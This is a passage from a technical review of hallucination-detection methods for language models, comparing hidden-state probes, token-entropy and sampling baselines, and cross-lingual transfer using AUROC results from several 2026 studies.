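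The groups differ in training as well as access. SAPLMA and PRISM learn from truth labels for the same dataset, whereas the text and probability methods mostly need no training. Some of the apparent advantage of hidden states may therefore come from the labels. MIND is the main exception among the hidden-state methods because it trains on labels that a program generates. It is the best detector in 13 of the 32 combinations.

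Performance also depends strongly on the task. SAPLMA reaches 0.93 on tool use with Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.57 on summaries with Llama-3.2-3B. No detector exceeds 0.70 on summaries with any of the four models. Summaries often combine many claims, and a single label for the whole text may hide a small error among correct statements.

There are two reasons for some caution about these results. None of the more than 500 AUROCs in the main table is below 0.50, although many are close to it. A score that contains no information should have an AUROC below 0.50 about half the time, so Li and colleagues may have reversed the scores whose AUROC came out below 0.50. This would make the weakest detectors look slightly better than they are. Also, two different probability methods have identical results to two decimals on four of the eight tasks for Qwen3-8B, which looks like a copying error.

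The labels are another source of uncertainty. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) found that no existing test collection met every requirement on its list, which included long source texts and realistic label errors. The paper introduces TRIVIA+ to fill these gaps, with careful human labels and three additional sets containing deliberate errors. Wrong labels made the detectors less accurate, so results that rely on labels from a judge model such as GPT-4o-mini could misstate how well a detector would do with better labels.

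### Where the two studies agree and conflict

The next table compares Hussain and Kantarcioglu's RAGTruth results with those of Li and colleagues. It also gives the range of Li and colleagues' question-answering results across the four models.

| Detector | RAGTruth, Hussain and Kantarcioglu | RAGTruth, Li and colleagues | Question answering, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.46 | 0.70 to 0.78 | 0.74 to 0.81 |
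| PRISM | 0.39 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| MIND | 0.51 | 0.63 to 0.84 | 0.75 to 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.49 | 0.51 to 0.74 | 0.65 to 0.81 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.54 | 0.61 to 0.71 | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| HaloScope | 0.51 | 0.57 to 0.61 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| EigenScore | 0.50 | 0.53 to 0.56 | 0.59 to 0.64 |

Both studies found that SAPLMA, one of the oldest and simplest probes, was among the best detectors. Both also found HaloScope and EigenScore much weaker than the papers that introduced them had reported. The agreement on SAPLMA is fairly convincing because the two studies used different answers, labels and models. The evidence on HaloScope is weaker because Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested a different formula.

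The two studies disagree most about MIND, which was near chance on five of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's six datasets but often the best detector in OpenHalDet. The different training labels are the most obvious possible cause. A classifier that learns to predict entropy can't do much better than entropy itself, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu found token probabilities almost useless. But the studies also conflict on token probabilities. In OpenHalDet, perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable an answer is under the model that wrote it, reached 0.62 to 0.74 on RAGTruth.

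The OpenHalDet figures are probably the better guide to live use, because each model wrote the answers that its detectors scored. They suggest that a good probe has an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8 on questions and source-based answers, which is useful for sorting but far below 0.91. When Parchiev and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write its own answers to SQuAD questions, their best probe reached a similar 0.78, ten points lower than on RAGTruth's ready-made answers to questions. The datasets differ, so the gap may not be due to who wrote the answers.

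Even the OpenHalDet figures may be too high, because a probe can still raise its score by recognising hard questions. Both studies also score whole answers. Parchiev and colleagues' best probe had an AUROC of 0.76 on individual characters in a dataset of marked spans.

### Transfer to other languages and datasets

In most of these tests, the training and test answers come from the same dataset. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested what happens when the language or dataset changes between training and testing. It used 772 questions from TruthfulQA, their Arabic translations, and HalluScore, a separate set of Arabic questions. Six models with roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters wrote answers, and GPT-4o judged whether they were correct.

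The detector extends HalluShift. It measures how hidden states and attention patterns change between layers, then feeds these measurements and statistics of the token probabilities to a small neural network trained on the labels. The table shows AUROCs over the six models.

| Training data | Test data | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, English | same | 0.72 | 0.67 to 0.83 |
| TruthfulQA, Arabic | same | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.79 |
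| HalluScore, Arabic | same | 0.68 | 0.57 to 0.80 |
| TruthfulQA, English | TruthfulQA, Arabic | 0.63 | 0.43 to 0.78 |
| TruthfulQA, Arabic | TruthfulQA, English | 0.58 | 0.44 to 0.66 |
| TruthfulQA, Arabic | HalluScore, Arabic | 0.70 | 0.55 to 0.86 |
| HalluScore, Arabic | TruthfulQA, Arabic | 0.68 | 0.44 to 0.74 |
| TruthfulQA, English | HalluScore, Arabic | 0.65 | 0.58 to 0.76 |
| HalluScore, Arabic | TruthfulQA, English | 0.59 | 0.51 to 0.65 |

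Training a detector in one language and testing it in the other lowers its score by an average of 0.12 for tests in Arabic and 0.14 for tests in English. The drop varies widely between models. With Phi-4-mini, the detector trained on English worked as well on Arabic (0.78) as one trained on Arabic. With SILMA, a model optimised for Arabic, transfer failed in both directions, with scores of 0.43 and 0.44. Alansari and colleagues suggest that multilingual models represent the two languages more similarly, which fits these two cases. But with Aya, which is also multilingual, the score on English tests fell from 0.83 with English training data to 0.57 with Arabic training data.

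Alansari and colleagues also helped the detector adapt to the new language by rescaling the features of the test answers separately, so that their distribution matched that of the training answers' features. This requires no labels, but it requires a batch of answers in the new language, which a system would not have when scoring its first Arabic answer.

Changing the dataset within Arabic seems to hurt performance less, and for four of the six models, training on TruthfulQA even gave better results on HalluScore than training on HalluScore did. Alansari and colleagues attribute this to HalluScore's noisier examples, but a shortage of correct answers is at least as good an explanation. For Phi-4-mini, the classifier trained and tested on HalluScore had the same F1, 97.77%, in all six runs. Calling all 206 test answers hallucinated would give that same value, because 197 of them are. The AUROC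 for that model therefore depends on how the nine correct answers rank. With so few, an uninformative score could easily get an AUROC anywhere between 0.31 and 0.69, so the rise from 0.57 to 0.72 when training on TruthfulQA may be due to chance.

Alvi and colleagues report smaller losses for languages that are common in the models' training data. They translated HaluEval, including its answers, and with Mistral-7B their detector had an AUROC of 0.98 in English, 0.96 in French, 0.89 in Bangla and 0.79 in Amharic. They do not make clear whether the classifier learned from English examples alone, so these figures may not measure transfer between languages. Translation would also preserve many differences between HaluEval's right and wrong answers, since a full sentence in English usually remains a full sentence in French.

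## What hidden states add to the visible output

Anyone who runs a language model already has the prompt, the answer and usually the token probabilities, and can ask the same question again. A probe's AUROC on its own doesn't show whether it is worth adding to all this. Li, Ma and Wang (a different group from the one behind OpenHalDet) therefore measured the added predictive value of hidden states:

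$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(S + H) - \text{AUROC}(S)$$

$S$ is a predictor built from output-side information, and $S + H$ is the same predictor with the score from a hidden-state probe added. If the probe has learned only information already in $S$, the gain $\Delta_H$ is zero, even if the probe predicts well alone.

### Five blocks and a sixth score

The experiment uses two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, the model reads the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and must give its identifier from one of two public catalogues, ATT&CK or CWE. An answer counts as an error if it contains an identifier that is neither in the catalogue nor copied from the prompt. A real identifier for the wrong technique or weakness counts as correct, so the labels only measure whether the model invents identifiers. In the multiple-choice task, an answer is an error if it differs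 from the reference answer.

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each produced about 8,700 usable recall answers and 1,750 multiple-choice answers. On recall, 8.0% of Qwen's answers and 3.8% of Llama's were wrong. On multiple choice, both models were wrong 18 to 19% of the time.

Li, Ma and Wang sorted the output-side information into five blocks:

| Block | Recall task | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | the identifiers | the chosen letter |
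| Form | length, layout, number and position of identifiers | option lengths, shared wording |
| Text | the whole response | the text of the chosen option |
| Generation signals | token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, stated confidence | probabilities of the four letters, agreement among repeated answers |
| Prompt | the prompt and the type of task | the question and all options |

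Stacking combines the blocks. A separate logistic regression for each block scores every answer, and another learns to weight the five scores. The version with hidden states receives the same five scores plus a sixth from a probe, so any difference in AUROC comes from that extra score.

The final regression has to learn from scores on answers that were not used to train the block classifiers. A text block can have up to 100,000 features, enough for its classifier to fit its training answers almost perfectly. If the final regression learned from scores on those same answers, it would give the text block far too much weight.

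All six answers to a recall prompt go into the same set, training or test, so having seen a prompt in training can't raise a classifier's test score. The probe reads one layer, at 70% of the model's depth. It averages the hidden states over the identifier tokens in the recall task and uses the hidden state at the answer letter's token in multiple choice.

### Small gains on one task, larger on the other

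| Model and task | Hidden states alone | Output side | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9438 | 0.9889 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) |
| Llama, recall | 0.9148 | 0.9712 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8292 | 0.8198 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7916 | 0.7465 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) |
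| Llama, multiple choice, full response included | 0.7916 | 0.7689 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 (0.0264 to 0.0515) |

Hidden states improve the prediction in every row, but they add least on the task where they do best alone.

The last row shows that a baseline that omits visible text can exaggerate the gain from hidden states. Qwen usually replies with a single letter, while Llama writes an explanation with a median length of 886 characters. The original text block contained only the chosen option, so it left out nearly everything Llama wrote. Including the full response removed about a third of Llama's gain but hardly changed Qwen's, which fell from 0.0289 to 0.0277.

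For Qwen on multiple choice, the generation signals alone are a slightly better baseline than all five blocks combined, with an AUROC of 0.8256 compared with 0.8198. The other four blocks have AUROCs from 0.49 to 0.58 and seem to add mostly noise. Measured against the generation signals alone, the gain is 0.023 instead of 0.029.

### Why 0.94 can add almost nothing

On Qwen's recall answers, a classifier that sees only the identifier reaches 0.9826. The catalogue is fixed, so an identifier has the same label wherever it appears. The answers contain only 870 distinct identifiers, each used about twelve times on average. Roughly 94% of the identifier mentions in a test set also occur in the training set, so a classifier can do very well by remembering which identifiers were invented.

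The probe's vector is an average over the tokens of those same identifiers, so the probe can use the same shortcut. If it used only that shortcut, it could still reach 0.94 alone but would add nothing to a predictor that already has the identifier. Neither classifier is necessary for this task, because looking up the identifier in the catalogue gives the label directly.

A better probe still adds little to the visible output. Li, Ma and Wang turned each identifier into a sentence asserting that it exists in the catalogue, ran Qwen on the sentence and trained a probe on the new hidden states. The probe's AUROC on its own rose from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain from combining it with the output rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

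Much of the contrast between the tasks arises because the recall baseline was already close to the maximum AUROC. At 0.9889, it left even a perfect detector only 0.0111 to gain. One minus the AUROC is the share of pairs that a detector ranks in the wrong order. Hidden states reduced that share by about 14% for both models on recall, and by 16% for Qwen and 17% for Llama on multiple choice with the full response included. By this measure, they helped about equally on both tasks. Still, the reduction on recall corrects only 16 pairs in every 10,000, which is unlikely to justify running a probe.

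### What the experiment leaves open

Li, Ma and Wang also wanted to test on identifiers that never appeared in training. This meant keeping together all answers that shared a prompt or an identifier, but these links joined 99.2% of Qwen's recall answers into one group, so no useful split was possible.

As a partial substitute, they divided the identifiers into five sets and tested on one set at a time, labelling each answer only by its identifiers from that set. The baseline fell to 0.809 and the gain rose to 0.029. The lower baseline is consistent with familiar identifiers accounting for much of the original 0.989, but the new labels also changed the task.

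The multiple-choice result is also limited because the text classifiers count words and short strings of letters, which is a poor way to judge how hard a question is. The prompt block reaches only 0.58. The hidden states come from a model that has processed the question's meaning. Each question has only one scored answer, so there is no within-question AUROC to show whether the probe detects wrong answers or hard questions. A language model fine-tuned to read the question and answer might capture some of the same gain without using the answering model's hidden states.

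The results also come from two fairly small models stored in 8 bits, tested in one field with one rule for choosing the layer. For nearly all of Qwen's recall answers, the program had dropped some invalid token probabilities. After a repair, the gain was still very small, at 0.0028.

### How much the first token shows

A strong output-side score can be very cheap. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, use the probabilities at a single position: the first token of the answer that carries content, after any spaces, punctuation or lead-in such as "Answer:". They take the 100 most probable tokens there, rescale their probabilities to sum to one, and compute

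$$\phi = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

where $H$ is the entropy. This is a reliability score. It is 1 if a single token has all the probability, 0.85 if two tokens are equally likely, 0.5 if ten are, and 0 if all 100 are.

The idea is that the first token of a short factual answer often determines which name or date the model gives. If the model could give any of several answers, the probabilities for that token should already show the spread, and sampling ten answers would be a slow way to estimate it.

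Gabriel and Wang tested this on 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA, without passages, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A larger model judged the answers against the references.

| Score | Answers generated | PopQA | TriviaQA | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token entropy | 1 | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Agreement in meaning | 11 | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Confidence stated in words | 1 | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

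The first token's advantage over agreement between repeated answers is statistically clear in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so the paper reasonably describes the two as matched. Combining them raised the AUROC by an average of 0.021 over the first token alone, so repeated answers add a little but require eleven times as much generation.

The method gives a high reliability score when a model confidently starts a false answer. It also does so when the model is uncertain between two people with the same first name, because that uncertainty appears only at the surname. The method was not tested on long answers or on answers based on documents.

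This result matters for probes that read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, because when the model starts its answer directly, that state produces the first token's probabilities. Such a probe may partly be relearning the first-token entropy, which anyone with access to the probabilities can compute without training. Gabriel and Wang did not compare their score with a probe, so how much the two overlap is unknown.

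### Larger gains, and what the baselines omit

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) reports a much larger gain for one model. Probes on the hidden state at the last prompt token predicted whether the answer would be correct, and the baselines predicted this from features of the question, such as its words, length and subject. On samples of PopQA and TriviaQA with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B was 21 to 25 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline. For Qwen3-1.7B on Kazei's own set of 784 questions, the gain was 3 points or less, which is within the variation between test folds.

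Llama's signal also carried over between datasets, keeping about 81% of its margin. Kazei notes that one stage of Llama 3's training taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, which may have made its knowledge easier to read. But the baselines don't include output probabilities. On PopQA, first-token entropy alone reached 0.887 for the larger Llama-3.1-8B, so entropy might account for a good part of those 21 to 25 points.

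A baseline can use even less information. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) controls for prompt length, a single number, when it tests whether a probe can predict success on programming tasks.

On long text, the gap between probes and uncertainty scores is large. These are AUROCs from Obeso and colleagues for their simple linear probe on entities and for two output-side scores:

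| Model and test set | Linear probe | Token entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, long factual answers | 0.867 | 0.712 | 0.714 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, long medical answers | 0.873 | 0.647 | 0.604 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, short trivia answers | 0.918 | 0.938 | 0.910 |

Plain token entropy beats the linear probe on short answers from the smaller model, but the probe is ahead by 0.15 or more on long answers. The comparison did not combine the two scores, and only the probe was trained on labels. A classifier trained on the text might close some of the gap, for instance by learning that models often invent legal citations.

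*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) strengthened the baseline the most. Kirin tested Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs each token through the same layers four times. Kirin gave the model logic puzzles and read its hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only answers that had not stated a conclusion by then. Token probabilities alone had an AUROC of 0.515, and adding hidden states raised it to 0.758.

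The gain shrank when the baseline included facts about the puzzle, such as the number of rules and the steps in the proof. On 1,164 new puzzles, this baseline reached 0.681 and hidden states raised it to 0.734, a gain of 0.053 with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. This baseline is somewhat too strong because it includes which option is correct, information a real detector would not have.

Puzzle difficulty explains only part of the probe's performance. In 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, compared with only 52% for token probabilities and puzzle facts. But a fine-tuned text model that read the same 48 tokens reached 72%, and a simple classifier based on word counts reached 75%, so whatever the probe detected within a puzzle was evidently also in the visible text. Kirin found that the probe worked mainly when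 the wrong answer would go on to state its conclusion sooner than the right one.

An early test on school mathematics (GSM8K) showed a gain of 0.066 at the end of the reasoning. Kirin later found that many of those answers were marked wrong only because the model ran out of tokens. A new test with a longer token limit showed a gain of 0.059 early in the reasoning, but the interval (−0.039 to 0.156) included zero.

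*Masked by Consensus* (2026) distinguishes "privileged knowledge", which only the answering model's hidden states contain, from information that any model could extract from the question. Whether the answering model recalled a fact is an example of privileged knowledge. One can test for such knowledge by training a second probe on another model's hidden states for the same question. If this probe predicts the first model's errors equally well, the answering model's own states gave no advantage. The entity probes also work on other models' text, so much of their signal is probably not privileged. Such a probe can still be useful for assessing text with little compute, but it isn't evidence that the model has some private awareness of its errors.

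### What hidden states can replace

A small gain over everything else does not make hidden states useless, because collecting everything else can be expensive. Li, Ma and Wang also ran the experiment without the generation signals, which include the repeated answers. Their figures allow a comparison of two ways to fill the gap:

| Model and task | Four remaining blocks | With generation signals | With hidden states instead |
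|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9853 | 0.9889 | 0.9891 |
| Llama, recall | 0.9668 | 0.9712 | 0.9725 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.5684 | 0.8198 | 0.8251 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.5595 | 0.7465 | 0.7816 |

In all four cases, hidden states do at least as well as the generation signals they replace. A reported gain means little without its baseline. In the same table, for example, hidden states add 0.257 to the four remaining blocks on Qwen's multiple-choice answers, but only 0.029 when the generation signals are already included.

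However, Li, Ma and Wang did not test repeated answers, which are slow to produce, separately from token probabilities, which take almost no extra computation. The first-token result suggests that the probabilities might provide most of the useful information in the generation signals. If so, a system could skip the repeated answers without needing hidden states to replace them.

Avoiding extra sampling saves substantial time. With Llama3-8B, Tong and colleagues needed about 98 seconds to generate 100 answers and collect the signals for HaluNet, plus 0.12 seconds to score them. Methods that generate extra answers took 727 to 760 seconds. Token entropy took 105 seconds, so hidden states have no speed advantage over probabilities. But in tests that removed one kind of signal at a time, the versions of HaluNet that used hidden states consistently did better than those limited to probabilities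 and entropy.

Hidden states are also available before the answer is complete, whereas checking agreement requires several finished answers. First-token entropy is available just as early for short answers, but entropy is less helpful in longer text. According to *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), Snel and Oh found that entropy detects the first token of an unsupported span in RAGTruth with an AUROC near 0.8, but is close to chance on the rest of the span. This may be because the second half of an invented name is easy to predict once the model has written the first half. A probe can learn to keep flagging the later tokens, although acting on such flags during generation also spoils some correct text.

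A system that already samples several answers may gain less from an early probe. In Kirin's tests, the probe added nothing measurable to decisions about when to withhold an answer once the baseline included how much the finished answers agreed. In the multiple-choice results, however, hidden states added about 0.03 to 0.04 even with repeated answers in the baseline.
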